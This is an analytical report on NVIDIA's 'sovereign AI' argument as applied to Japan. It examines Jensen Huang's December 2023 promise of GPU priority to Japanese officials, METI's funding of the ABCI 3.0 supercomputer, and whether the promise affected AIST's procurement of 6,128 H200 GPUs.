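# NVIDIA's sovereign AI pitch to Japan and the GPU supply for the ABCI 3.0 supercomputer

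## Japan's shortage of AI computing in 2023 and what NVIDIA means by sovereign AI

"Sovereign AI" means a country's ability to produce artificial intelligence with its own infrastructure, data and people. NVIDIA, the American company whose chips train most large AI models, has promoted the term since 2023, and Japan was among the first countries it applied the term to. By December of that year, Japan was badly short of computing power for AI, and NVIDIA was already arguing that countries should own some. That month Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, met Japan's prime minister and economy minister in Tokyo and promised to try to give the country priority for scarce chips. About a year later, a Japanese public research institute began running ABCI 3.0, a shared AI supercomputer with 6,128 NVIDIA chips.

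### GPUs, exaflops and the queue for chips

The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do thousands of simple calculations at once. GPUs were first used for video games, but they also suit neural networks, because training one consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers. Engineers rate such machines in flops, the number of calculations with decimal numbers they can do each second. A petaflops is a million billion flops, and an exaflops is a billion billion.

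A flops figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the machine uses for each number. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits (FP64). AI training can use 16 (FP16) and sometimes 8 (FP8), and GPUs process these shorter numbers much faster. In *AIST Taps HPE And Nvidia For Next-Gen AI Cloud Machine*, the trade publication The Next Platform puts the ABCI system that Japan had in 2023 at 56.6 petaflops in FP64 and 851.5 petaflops in FP16, about fifteen times as much.

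OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and through 2023 cloud companies, start-ups and governments tried to buy the same few models of GPU, above all NVIDIA's H100. Supply could not grow as fast as demand. NVIDIA designs its chips and pays other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. Each H100 also needs stacks of fast memory mounted beside the processor in a specialised packaging step, and new packaging lines take many months to build.

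NVIDIA charged high prices for its GPUs but did not auction them or raise prices until the queue disappeared. Buyers therefore had to wait, and the company's decisions about who got chips first began to matter almost as much as the price. A big American cloud company could offer huge repeat orders, but a Japanese public institute had much less to bargain with, because it buys one machine every few years, with government money and through a server maker that must itself obtain the GPUs. A promise of priority from NVIDIA's chief executive could save such a buyer months, or make no difference if the chips would have arrived on time anyway.

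Supply has stayed tight since. In its November results, NVIDIA (2025) said cloud GPUs were sold out, and Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026) reported that the company had warned of shortages of memory components.

### ABCI before version 3.0

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) runs the country's industrial policy. It also oversees the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), the public research institute that owns the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI). ABCI is a supercomputer at Kashiwa, near Tokyo, that companies, universities and public laboratories share over the network. It opened in August 2018 after a year of trials on a prototype.

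The specifications for each generation in the table come from *ABCI 3.0* (Takano, Takizawa and colleagues, 2024), AIST's own paper on the system, and the names of the builders come from The Next Platform.

| System | Start | GPUs | Peak speed in FP16 | Builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (AAIC) | 2017 | 400 NVIDIA P100 | 8.6 petaflops | NEC |
| ABCI 1.0 | 2018 | 4,352 NVIDIA V100 | 550 petaflops | Fujitsu |
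| ABCI 2.0 (an extension of 1.0) | 2021 | 960 NVIDIA A100 | 300 petaflops | Fujitsu |

Two Japanese companies assembled these machines, both using NVIDIA's chips. AIST had therefore been an NVIDIA customer for more than six years by the time of the December 2023 events in Tokyo. The table also indicates how fast this equipment ages, since the 2021 extension had fewer than a quarter as many GPUs as the original machine but more than half its speed.

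By 2023 ABCI was too small. METI's *生成AI開発力強化に向けた取組について* (2024), a slide deck on strengthening Japan's ability to develop generative AI, describes domestic AI computing as overwhelmingly insufficient. ABCI had the country's largest capacity for AI, roughly 0.8 exaflops, but according to the deck, the world's leading models appeared to have used more than ten times as much. ABCI's capacity was shared by 2,973 users at the end of March 2023, 87 per cent of them from outside AIST.

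METI's comparison is rough. The ministry hedges it, names no model and does not state the precision, although 0.8 exaflops matches the FP16 figure for ABCI 1.0 and 2.0 together. An equal split of that capacity would have given each user about 0.29 petaflops, slightly less than a single A100 provides. In practice, jobs are queued and most accounts are idle at any moment, but a developer who wanted hundreds of GPUs for weeks was competing with everyone else on the system.

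Takano and colleagues at AIST, which operates ABCI, similarly write that demand for generative AI had outgrown what ABCI could supply promptly. They also list Japanese language models that developers built on it, including PLaMo, from the Tokyo company Preferred Networks, and Swallow, from AIST and what is now the Institute of Science Tokyo. The shortage slowed Japanese developers and limited the size of the projects they could try, but it did not stop them.

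METI first helped developers by renting computing for them. From February 2024 it paid for selected Japanese teams to train models on Google Cloud, and a second group started on Microsoft Azure that May. The slides list budgets of 8.45 billion yen for the first group and 1 billion yen for the second. This was an awkward stopgap for a ministry worried about relying on foreign computing, and it shows how little capacity Japanese suppliers had to rent out.

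### NVIDIA's argument, premise by premise

NVIDIA's standard definition of sovereign AI comes from a company blog post, Lee's *What Is Sovereign AI?*, which describes a nation's capability to produce AI using "its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". *The sovereignty trap* (2024), a critical essay from the Digital Forensic Research Lab, dates the post to 28 February 2024. Huang had already used the phrase in a November 2023 earnings call, a few weeks before the Tokyo trip, according to the Philippine Daily Inquirer article *Sovereign AI* (2024). SiliconANGLE's *The rising tide of sovereign AI* (2024) quotes him from an interview in late 2023 as saying that every country "needs to build their sovereign AI", and adds that he was not the first technology chief to call for this, naming IBM as an earlier example.

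The argument starts with the claim that a model reflects the habits of the people who produced its training text, speech and images, so one trained mainly on English material will handle Japanese and Japanese customs less well. Lee therefore wants local teams to train models on local data. Japan offers decent evidence for this. According to an entry in the OECD's policy database, *AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure 3.0 (ABCI 3.0)* (2026), the Swallow team got better results on Japanese tasks through continual pre-training, which means taking a finished model and training it further on new text. But at least one version of Swallow started from Llama 3.1, a model by the American company Meta, so the improvement came from Japanese data and did not require starting with a Japanese model.

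Huang also argues that a country should process its data at home. VentureBeat quotes him saying that countries "can't afford to export their country's knowledge" and culture for somebody else to "resell AI back to them". The argument is partly about control and partly about money, and the Japanese government was already familiar with the financial part. In its slides, METI puts Japan's "digital deficit", its net payments abroad for digital services, at 5.4 trillion yen in 2023, and warns that the gap will widen if the country comes to depend on foreign AI.

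If a country's data stays at home, the machines that process it must be there too. NVIDIA proposes an "AI factory" for this, a term Lee uses for a data centre built for the heaviest AI work, where "data comes in and intelligence comes out". A country could own a public machine, subsidise local cloud companies, or let a foreign cloud company build a data centre there, so the premise is less demanding than it looks. Lee mentions the first two options.

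The last premise is that NVIDIA can supply the equipment. Lee doesn't argue for this but gives examples of organisations that were using or installing NVIDIA hardware: a French cloud company with 1,016 H100s, an Italian telecoms operator, the Tata group in India and Singapore's national supercomputing centre. Lee writes that Japan is "going all in". The premise was a fair description of the market at the time, since a buyer who wanted a large AI machine quickly had few serious alternatives. But it is not part of the definition of sovereignty, and the first three premises give a reader no reason to prefer NVIDIA to any other supplier.

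### Whether Huang said it in Tokyo

NVIDIA's own posts do not say that Huang won Japan over to "sovereign AI" during his December 2023 visit. *Japan Enhances AI Sovereignty With Advanced ABCI 3.0 Supercomputer*, NVIDIA's July 2024 announcement of the new machine, uses the terms "AI sovereignty" and "technological independence" and mentions the visit a few paragraphs later. It quotes Huang's remarks in Tokyo only on AI factories, which he told the Japanese press would become "the bedrock of modern economies". Lee had used the same quotation in February without mentioning Japan.

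The two posts establish only that Huang talked about AI factories while in Tokyo, and that NVIDIA applied the sovereignty label to the visit and the machine in 2024. Huang may well have used the phrase "sovereign AI" in Tokyo too, since he had been using it with investors the month before. Lee also applies the label retroactively, presenting an NVIDIA programme that dates from 2019 as sovereign AI work. The customer had adopted the label by November 2024, when Takano and colleagues listed sovereign AI among the "national demands" that ABCI 3.0 should serve.

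### From a domestic data centre to a sovereign one

NVIDIA's definition of sovereign AI includes a country's "own infrastructure" but does not specify which layers of that infrastructure the country must own. DFRLab points out that governments can pursue sovereign AI in different ways, such as buying chips and building data centres, training national models or assembling datasets in national languages. Success at one does not ensure success at the others, and ABCI is a good case for distinguishing between them.

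Japan's position was strongest on location. AIST runs ABCI on its own site in Kashiwa, so a Japanese public body decides who may use it, for what and in what order. This also gives Japan some control over data, because a company that trains a model there need not hand its records to a foreign cloud provider. But the location doesn't determine who owns the training text or whether enough good Japanese text exists.

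In another NVIDIA post, *Japan Tech Leaders Supercharge Sovereign AI With NVIDIA AI Enterprise and Omniverse*, Osaki presents two models as contributions to Japan's sovereign AI vision. Japan's National Institute of Informatics developed LLM-jp-3-13B from scratch, while Swallow is based on Meta's Llama. A Japanese team can keep and modify its copy of Swallow indefinitely, but Meta decides whether there will be a better Llama to build the next version on.

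The claim to sovereignty does not hold for chips, because every GPU in every generation of ABCI came from NVIDIA, an American company. A domestic data centre full of imported GPUs lets a country control how it uses its computing power but gives it very little control over whether it can get more. METI implicitly acknowledges that chip supply is a separate problem, since its slides include another project to develop a more power-efficient AI chip at Preferred Networks.

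### Who profits, and the case for buying anyway

NVIDIA has an interest in blurring that distinction. A few large American cloud companies dominate its orders, and every government that decides it needs its own machine is another customer. DFRLab notes that by May 2024 the company was describing sovereign AI as a "multibillion dollar" business. In August 2025 Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, told investors to expect more than $20 billion in sovereign AI sales in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Data-centre revenue for that year was $193.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Data Center Revenue Reached $193.7 Billion in Fiscal 2026* (2026), so the sales Kress forecast would have been about a tenth of it.

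That share is imprecise because NVIDIA decides which sales count as sovereign AI. Lee's examples include private companies such as Tata and SoftBank, whose purchases could also be counted as ordinary cloud business. The summary of the latest quarterly results in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) divides data-centre revenue into $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industry and other enterprises, with no separate figure for sovereign customers.

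METI had its own reasons for wanting domestic computing, apart from NVIDIA's interest in selling chips. In its slides, the ministry argues that Japan should build large-scale computing at home, without depending excessively on other countries, to help its balance of payments, economic security and quality of service. It does not claim there that this requires Japanese chips.

Economic security is the strongest of these reasons. DFRLab acknowledges that calls for digital sovereignty come from real concerns that the United States could disrupt or shut down critical infrastructure on its own. A country that rents computing from an American cloud could lose access at any time, while one that has bought its GPUs is exposed mainly when it needs repairs, software updates or the next generation. If deliveries stopped, the installed machine would keep working, perhaps for years, and its owner could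 decide which hospital, laboratory or company used it first. Because each generation of ABCI fell behind quickly, owning the GPUs gives a country time more than independence, but that time would be useful in a supply crisis.

The payments argument is weaker. The digital deficit counts services, so replacing a foreign cloud subscription with a Japanese one reduces it, but the GPUs in the Japanese data centre are imported goods, which are recorded elsewhere in the accounts. Japan still keeps the operator's margin, the construction work and the engineering jobs. METI says little about service quality, and it notes on another slide that AI data centres are generally less sensitive to delay than ordinary ones, which weakens at least one reason for having them nearby.

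## The December 2023 meetings in Tokyo and the promise on GPU supply

Yasutoshi Nishimura, who led METI in 2023, had been talking about the shortage for months before Huang came to Tokyo. At an August press conference, he said Japan had to quickly build a basic ability to develop generative AI, and that his ministry was trying to expand computing (METI, 2023). The ministry could immediately invite developers to apply for support to train language models on ABCI, but anything much larger would need new GPUs.

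### From San Francisco to Tokyo

Nishimura met a group of technology executives in San Francisco on 13 November, while he was there for a summit of Pacific Rim economies. METI (2023) lists eight of them, including Huang and Lisa Su, the head of AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in data-centre GPUs. Others came from Tenstorrent, a start-up that designs AI chips, the server maker Super Micro, and Rapidus, a Japanese venture that aims to make advanced chips in Hokkaido. According to the ministry, the executives described the latest trends and said they intended to pursue joint projects, and Nishimura offered strong support for specific ones. The ministry's account does not mention GPU supply.

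Two days later, Nishimura visited Super Micro's stand at an exhibition, where staff showed him the insides of servers with NVIDIA GPUs and others with a Japanese chip from Preferred Networks, according to the ministry's summary of the trip (METI, 2023).

Huang met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Tokyo on Monday 4 December. According to a Kyodo story on the news platform Nordot, Huang told reporters afterwards that Kishida had asked for as many GPUs as possible. The Japan Times reported that Huang said demand was very high but that he had promised to do "our very, very best to prioritize Japan's requirements for GPUs". He also named Japanese companies that NVIDIA would work with, including SoftBank, the telecoms group NTT and the cloud company Sakura Internet.

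Huang met Nishimura the next morning. In opening remarks that reporters could hear, he said NVIDIA would set up an AI research laboratory, invest in start-ups, educate the public about AI and "build a network of AI factories here in Japan". Bloomberg's *Nvidia seeks to build out AI ecosystem in tech-hungry Japan* also quotes Nishimura, who said Japan needed NVIDIA's GPUs to develop its own generative AI and "we cannot do it without collaborating".

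Nishimura then briefed the press. The transcript, METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), is the best official record of the talks. He said NVIDIA would "appropriately respond" to Japan's request for GPUs, and that Huang had already told him so in San Francisco. Huang had therefore given the assurance about three weeks before he repeated it to the prime minister. Nishimura did not say whether Huang gave it at the group meeting or in a separate conversation.

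### What the promise committed NVIDIA to

Kishida's request did not specify a number of GPUs, so no delivery could have fully met it. Huang offered to try to move Japanese orders forward, which could mean earlier delivery without any additional chips. He promised only to try, so late delivery would not necessarily have broken his promise.

Nishimura's phrase is even weaker, since a supplier can respond appropriately to a request by turning down part of it. The exact English wording is limited evidence, because METI labels the text a provisional translation. But Nishimura did not claim that NVIDIA had guaranteed anything, and a minister who had obtained a guarantee would have had good reason to announce it.

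The promise became stronger as other outlets retold it. Jiji Press, citing Nishimura, reported that Huang had shown readiness to deliver more GPUs. Chiang's *Nvidia CEO commited to provide more GPUs to Japan*, in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, drew on Nikkei and Kyodo reports and said Huang had committed to Kishida's request for as many GPUs as possible, which goes further than Huang's quoted words.

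It is also unclear who the promise was supposed to benefit, since GPUs are usually ordered by companies and institutes rather than countries. Chiang says Kishida asked on behalf of Japanese companies, while Nishimura spoke of Japan's AI computing in general and then of AIST. SoftBank and AIST could easily have wanted the same chips in the same month, and NVIDIA could have kept its promise to "Japan" by supplying SoftBank first and the public supercomputer later.

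None of the accounts of the meetings from METI, NVIDIA or the press mentions a quantity, a delivery date, a price or a contract. NVIDIA does publish quantities when it has a project to announce. Its 2025 announcement with South Korea covered a planned deployment of more than 250,000 GPUs, according to a summary by Quiver Quantitative, a financial data site. For the national facility that Japan announced in July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) gave a figure of 27,500. The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots* notes that the 2026 release also has no purchase price or deal value, so the missing price in 2023 is unremarkable. The missing quantity matters more, because without it nobody outside the talks could later check whether NVIDIA had delivered.

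NVIDIA soon stopped mentioning the promise. When it announced in July 2024 that ABCI 3.0 would give a Japanese public institute thousands of GPUs, it recalled Huang's visit and listed his pledges as joint research, investment in start-ups, product support, training and education, but left out GPU priority. NVIDIA may not have wanted other customers to know that Japan had been moved ahead of them, or Japan may not have received priority at all.

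### The link to ABCI

Nishimura linked the talks to ABCI more directly at his press conference than Huang did in public. The minister told reporters that AIST and NVIDIA had cooperated for years, including on the supply of GPUs. He said he had suggested a stronger partnership, and that Huang had "expressed his willingness to work out the specifics". Nishimura said he had also described plans to strengthen ABCI, develop models and add computing capacity, using 190 billion yen from a supplementary budget, and that Huang appreciated those efforts.

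METI raised ABCI and the funding for expanding Japan's computing with NVIDIA the day after Huang's promise to Kishida. The minister reported that Japan had made a proposal and that NVIDIA was willing to discuss it. He did not say that NVIDIA had reserved GPUs for ABCI, and he named no chip model. Showing that the Tokyo meetings led to ABCI 3.0 would therefore require evidence from the purchase itself.

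### Data centres, not chip plants

Some coverage of the second meeting got its main point wrong. Silicon UK's *Nvidia To Build Network Of AI Chip Plants In Japan* reported that the company would build semiconductor plants with local partners. Lim's (2023) Fortune article, *Nvidia is promising to help Japan get the AI chips it needs*, originally cited a Bloomberg report with the same error. Fortune later added a correction explaining that Huang had meant data centres when he said "AI factories", though a photo caption on the page still mentions chip plants.

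The mistake was easy to make because NVIDIA used a manufacturing word for a building full of computers, and Huang used it in a country that was spending heavily on chip factories. The Japan Times noted that less than two weeks earlier, parliament had passed an extra budget with about 2 trillion yen for chip investment, some of it expected to go to TSMC and Rapidus. Huang had also said on the Monday that the chip industry Japan was fostering would "be able to produce GPUs". He was making a prediction about other companies' plants, and Lim cites an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that Japan's most advanced plants were about a decade behind the leaders.

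A plant in Japan that could make NVIDIA's GPUs would have reduced the country's reliance on imported chips, at least for that step of production, whereas new data centres increase that reliance.

### What became of the other pledges

The AI factories have come furthest. By November 2024, Sakura Internet, one of the companies Huang named after he met Kishida, was planning to expand from 2,000 to nearly 4,000 GPUs of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. According to NVIDIA, it intended to offer about 10,800 GPUs after adding the newer Blackwell generation. The facility announced in July 2026 is larger still. The phrase "we will build" overstated NVIDIA's part, which is mainly to supply the equipment and the design. Sakura is expanding its own cloud service, and the Japanese company Noetra is setting up the 2026 site with METI's support.

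Huang had offered to invest in start-ups, and NVIDIA invested in at least one in Japan, Sakana AI, in September 2024. In *Japan’s Startups Drive AI Innovation With NVIDIA Accelerated Computing*, a company post from November 2024, Wright counts more than 370 Japanese members of Inception, NVIDIA's support programme for young companies, but joining Inception is not the same as receiving an investment.

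The training pledge was so vague that almost any event would satisfy it. NVIDIA reports that more than 900 people attended its AI Day in Tokyo, which had about two dozen sessions on subjects such as robotics, quantum computing and AI factories. Wright puts the company's developer community in Japan at 250,000. These figures show that many Japanese engineers use NVIDIA's tools, but not how many the company trained or whether they would have learned the tools anyway.

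There is less evidence of progress on the research base than on the other promises. Nishimura and Bloomberg both reported it as a facility that NVIDIA would establish in Japan. By July 2024 NVIDIA was describing the pledge as one to "collaborate on research", with no mention of a laboratory. Collaboration followed in November 2025, when the company signed a memorandum with RIKEN, Japan's largest general research institute. The memorandum covers exchanges of researchers, joint seminars and plans for joint projects, according to RIKEN's *Collaborative agreement with NVIDIA* (2025). NVIDIA's long round-up of its Japanese work in July 2026 also mentions new supercomputers at RIKEN and work at AIST's quantum computing centre, but no research laboratory of its own in the country.

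NVIDIA's plans for South Korea were more definite that summer. The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Physical AI Research Begins in Korea* reports that on 5 June 2026 Huang announced an AI technology centre, probably in Seoul, and that NVIDIA was already recruiting for it. In July NVIDIA (2026) launched a joint laboratory in Seoul with the Korean university KAIST, with funding and internships for at least ten researchers a year. The Korean outlet Digital Today writes that NVIDIA runs its AI technology centres in only three or four places, "such as Singapore and Taiwan", but this partial list doesn't show whether Japan has one. Still, two and a half years after the Tokyo visit, NVIDIA was publicising a base in Seoul, and its review of Japan cited no comparable announcement.

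### A sales visit or a useful assurance

Much of the evidence fits the sceptical view that the trip was a sales visit. Huang arrived just after parliament had approved new technology funding, and the Japanese partners he named were NVIDIA customers. Each of his pledges would also help to sell GPUs later, since start-ups and engineers who learn on NVIDIA's tools tend to keep buying its chips. He also had reason to build ties with governments outside China, because the United States had tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China in October. Two days before Huang met Kishida, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had criticised NVIDIA for designing chips to fit just inside those limits.

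NVIDIA did not need Japan's orders that winter, because it could have sold the same hardware elsewhere. Lim reports data-centre revenue of $14.51 billion for the latest quarter, up 279 per cent from a year earlier. At the exchange rate The Japan Times used, the 190 billion yen that Nishimura mentioned was about $1.3 billion, less than a tenth of that quarter's revenue, and not all of it was for GPUs. If this was a sales trip, Huang was seeking orders several years away, when supply might have caught up with demand and a country with NVIDIA data centres would need new equipment for them.

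The shortage also made the assurance valuable. METI was about to spend public money on computing, and its worst outcome was a funded project with no chips. At his press conference on 5 December, Nishimura said it was important to "promptly secure computing resources first". He had few alternatives to NVIDIA, as AMD did not launch its MI300X, a direct competitor to the H100, until 6 December, the day after he met Huang. A public promise to the prime minister gave Japan modest leverage that a buyer of its size would not normally have had. Officials could cite the promise if a shipment was late, and leaving Japan at the back of the queue would have embarrassed Huang.

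The value of NVIDIA's promise to Japan depended on who else had been given the same one. Singapore wanted the same chips, and on the day Huang met Kishida, its deputy prime minister, Lawrence Wong, announced a plan to secure computing through partnerships with chipmakers and cloud companies, according to the Taipei Times. NVIDIA had booked $2.7 billion of revenue from Singapore in the previous quarter, more than from any market except the United States, China and Taiwan, although this figure is based on where customers were billed, not where the chips ended up. After Tokyo, Huang visited Singapore, Malaysia and Vietnam, and in Hanoi he talked about setting up a base there too. In late 2024 he attended the launch in Indonesia of a set of local-language models, which CRN Asia's *Japan and Indonesia’s AI journey goes into high speed with NVIDIA* presents as a sovereign AI initiative.

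It is unclear whether Huang promised any of these governments priority for GPUs. If he did, his promise to Japan was worth less, because NVIDIA can only move one buyer forward by moving another back. Japanese officials could not check this from public information, since NVIDIA does not disclose whose orders it fills first.

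## How ABCI 3.0 was funded and bought, and whether the promise mattered

The Japanese government publishes its budgets and larger purchases. Those records show when Japan had money for new GPUs, when AIST approached suppliers and when it chose one. These dates narrow the period in which Huang's promise could have made a difference.

### The 2023 supplementary budget

The 190 billion yen for AI computing that Nishimura described to reporters appears to be the total for three programmes. METI's *令和５年度補正予算の事業概要* (2023), a November summary of the ministry's projects in that year's supplementary budget, lists 116.6 billion yen for the Cloud Program, which subsidises private companies that build computing capacity in Japan, and 40 billion yen for AIST to expand ABCI. Later METI slides add 29 billion yen to help AI developers, partly by paying for their computing time. The three sums come to 185.6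 billion yen, which Nishimura presumably rounded up. ABCI's share was a little over a fifth of that total.

METI wanted to use the 40 billion yen to raise ABCI's capacity from 0.85 to 4.25 exaflops. The money had to cover racks, cooling and electrical work as well as GPUs. The ministry's targets were for the expanded machine to support at least ten research projects needing large-scale computing in fiscal 2025, which began in April of that year, and at least 40 in total by fiscal 2028.

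NVIDIA and METI give different accounts of ABCI's funding. NVIDIA wrote in its July 2024 announcement that METI had supported the project through the Economic Security Fund. METI's budget summary shows the state paying AIST directly with a fixed grant, which METI's slides class as part of AIST's facilities subsidy. The fund pays for the Cloud Program, and AIST is not among the six recipients METI lists for the 2023 funding.

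METI's account is more reliable, since the ministry was paying. NVIDIA probably used the name of the larger part, the Cloud Program, for the combined funding. It described ABCI 3.0 as part of a $1 billion initiative that also included cloud computing, and the 116.6 billion and 40 billion yen together were worth about $1.07 billion at the exchange rate of late 2023. The difference has some bearing on the sovereignty argument, because the Cloud Program is meant to secure the supply of a critical service, while METI justified the ABCI grant mainly as support for research.

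### The tender

AIST bought the machine under the title "large-scale cloud platform for developing real-world foundation models". A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and "real-world" means training on images, sound and sensor data from places such as factories. The award appears in a list of AIST's purchases published by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat. The entry does not name ABCI 3.0, but it almost certainly refers to that machine. An English tender summary from JETRO, the state trade agency, is titled *AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure for developing real-world foundation models 1 Set* (2023), which includes ABCI's full name. The contractor and the timing also fit.

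At the same time, AIST was buying a second, smaller system, a cloud platform for combining AI with quantum computing. JETRO's *Quantum-AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure 1 set* (2023) dates that tender to the day after Nishimura met Huang in San Francisco. The table lists both purchases alongside the talks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2023 | Huang meets Nishimura in San Francisco and gives his first assurance on GPUs |
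| 14 November 2023 | AIST opens the tender for the quantum-AI cloud |
| Late November 2023 | Parliament passes the supplementary budget |
| 4–5 December 2023 | Huang meets Kishida and Nishimura in Tokyo |
| 20 December 2023 | AIST asks suppliers for comments on the ABCI purchase, due by 13 February |
| 7 February 2024 | Fujitsu wins the quantum-AI cloud for 9.24 billion yen |
| 29 March 2024 | AIST opens the ABCI tender |
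| 31 May 2024 | The Japanese subsidiary of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) wins it for 34.87 billion yen |
| 11 July 2024 | HPE announces the machine |
| November 2024 | AIST starts opening ABCI 3.0 to users in stages |
| January 2025 | Planned date for full operation |

The ABCI tender was open to all qualified bidders, and AIST used a "comprehensive evaluation", which scores technical merit as well as price. HPE's price was 87 per cent of the 40 billion yen grant, which would have left about 5 billion yen for work on the building. In October 2024 AIST awarded HPE another contract, worth 315 million yen, without competitive bidding, to set up the system that manages ABCI's operations and users.

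The published records omit the technical specification, the losing bidders and AIST's own price estimate, so it is unclear whether AIST required NVIDIA GPUs or just received offers based on them. The purchase fell under the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, which limits buyers' ability to name a brand without accepting equivalents. But a specification can favour a brand without naming it, for example by requiring that users' existing software keep working. Takano and colleagues write that AIST kept ABCI 3.0's usage model basically the same to make migration easy. If AIST put that aim into the specification, a bidder offering another company's GPUs would have started at a disadvantage.

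HPE's win was more surprising than NVIDIA's. The Next Platform called it significant because the Japanese companies Fujitsu and NEC had built AIST's earlier machines. Fujitsu still won the quantum-AI cloud in February and, on 15 May, a contract worth about 6 billion yen for a quantum computer. But for the largest purchase, AIST chose an American server maker as well as American GPUs. In the earlier generations, a Japanese company had at least assembled the thousands of GPUs into one machine and gained experience from doing so.

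The companies did not mention priority when they announced the deal. In HPE's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise to deliver AIST’s next-generation supercomputer, for generative AI* (2024), Huang repeats his case for national AI infrastructure and AIST's executive officer, Yoshio Tanaka, talks about rising demand for computing, but neither says how AIST obtained its GPUs.

### What AIST got for the money

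ABCI 3.0 has 766 servers with eight H200s each, for a total of 6,128 GPUs. Takano and colleagues give its peak speed as 6.22 exaflops in FP16, about seven times that of ABCI 1.0 and 2.0 together. At roughly 0.99 petaflops each, the GPUs account for 6.07 exaflops, and the rest presumably comes from the servers' Intel processors.

A developer training a large model spreads the work over many nodes, which must constantly exchange results. AIST therefore connected the nodes with a network, also from NVIDIA, that lets either half of the machine send data to the other half at full speed. AIST can also divide a node into eight parts, so a user who needs only one GPU does not have to take all eight.

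The H200 has the same peak calculating speed as the H100, but it has more memory and higher bandwidth, which is the rate at which the GPU can read and write its memory. According to The Next Platform, memory rose 76 per cent, from 80 gigabytes in the original H100 to 141 gigabytes in the H200, and bandwidth rose 43 per cent, from 3.35 to 4.8 terabytes per second.

A language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. It would need at least two H100s but just fits on one H200. In practice, an operator also needs memory for the text the model is working on, and would probably use a second H200 or store the parameters at lower precision. Memory bandwidth matters because the model produces text a fragment at a time, and the GPU has to read nearly all the parameters for each fragment. When serving only one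 user, the GPU often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating.

Training a model requires several times as much memory per parameter as running it, because the GPUs also store the corrections to each parameter and running statistics about them. A node with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with 640 for eight H100s, so a team can train a given model on fewer nodes or fit a larger one on the same number. ABCI 3.0 is therefore better suited to large models than its flops figure alone indicates.

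ABCI 3.0 is larger than METI had planned. METI's target of 4.25 exaflops would have required about 4,300 H100s or H200s at 0.99 petaflops each, or only about 3,400 new GPUs if METI intended to keep the old 0.85 exaflops running and count it towards the total. AIST got 6,128, which is 43 per cent more than the higher estimate. This comparison assumes that METI's target was in FP16. That is likely because the METI summary says the machine would reach up to 8.5 exaflops on generative AI, double the target, and these GPUs run twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16.

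HPE's contract comes to about 5.7 million yen per GPU, including the rest of the system. The same sum spent on 4,300 GPUs would have come to 8.1 million yen each. METI may have budgeted cautiously, or competition in the tender may have lowered the price. Huang had promised to try to give Japan priority, not a discount, so the lower cost is weak evidence that he kept his promise. But the size of the order shows that by mid-2024 AIST could find a supplier willing to deliver far more GPUs than the ministry had planned for.

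### Whether the promise affected supply

The timing is the first reason to think the promise helped. AIST published its first purchase notice 15 days after the talks in which, according to METI, Nishimura raised ABCI with Huang. NVIDIA announced the H200 in November 2023, and AIST was running thousands of them a year later.

ABCI 3.0 was ready quickly by AIST's standards, opening to its first users about five months after AIST chose HPE. For ABCI 1.0, AIST chose Fujitsu in the autumn of 2017 and started service in August 2018, at least eight months later, at a time when GPUs were easier to get. The comparison favours ABCI 3.0, because AIST also had to build a data centre for ABCI 1.0, while in 2024 it only had to upgrade the power and cooling at the same site.

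The 2024 entry for ABCI 3.0 in TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers by measured speed, lists 479,232 cores. Each node has 96 processor cores and eight GPUs with 132 computing units each, or 1,152 in all, so the entry corresponds to exactly 416 nodes. The same method gives 1,088 nodes for ABCI 1.0, which was the whole machine. AIST therefore had at least 3,328 H200s working together within seven months of the award. The other 350 nodes may also have been installed by then but left out of the test.

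All of this is consistent with Japan having received priority, but could also have happened without it. The project did not depend on the promise, because parliament had passed the budget before Huang arrived in Tokyo. He had given an earlier assurance at a meeting in San Francisco, and METI's budget summary is dated only "November", so the date alone does not show which came first. Still, the ministry is unlikely to have worked out a 40 billion yen project, with performance targets up to 2028, in the few days after that meeting. AIST published the quantum-AI tender on 14 November, so it must have prepared it before the 13th.

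NVIDIA would probably have supplied the GPUs even without the promise, because AIST had used NVIDIA GPUs in every earlier generation of ABCI. The promise could mainly have affected delivery time.

AIST's procurement timetable weakens the case for even that effect. Priority for GPUs was especially valuable in December 2023, but AIST had no contractor until 31 May 2024, almost six months after Huang's meeting with Nishimura. Unless NVIDIA had set GPUs aside for a contractor that AIST had not yet chosen, the promise could only have shortened the wait after May. In July 2024, The Next Platform described H200s as "shipping in volume". This suggests that supply was growing by the time HPE needed the chips, which would make priority less important than it had seemed at the meeting. However, the phrase does not give a lead time, and the large cloud companies may have been taking most of the volume.

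HPE's role makes it even harder to tell whether NVIDIA's promise affected the GPU supply. AIST's contract was with HPE, which sells NVIDIA-based servers around the world and may have filled the order from GPUs it already expected to receive. In that case, AIST would have benefited from HPE's standing with NVIDIA rather than Japan's. NVIDIA could equally have given HPE extra GPUs because the customer was Japanese. The machine arrived on time, which is consistent with both explanations.

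In its announcement of ABCI 3.0, NVIDIA linked Huang's visit to its cooperation with METI "on research and education", but not to the supply of GPUs.

If the promise did help AIST, it is at least as likely to have helped with the quantum-AI cloud as with ABCI 3.0. Fujitsu won the quantum-AI cloud contract nine weeks after the Tokyo meetings, when the 2023 shortage was much more recent than it was when ABCI 3.0 was bought. The system evidently includes GPUs, because AIST bought GPU-compatible optimisation software for it in October 2024, according to the Cabinet Secretariat list. A smaller order would also have been easier for NVIDIA to prioritise without upsetting its largest customers.

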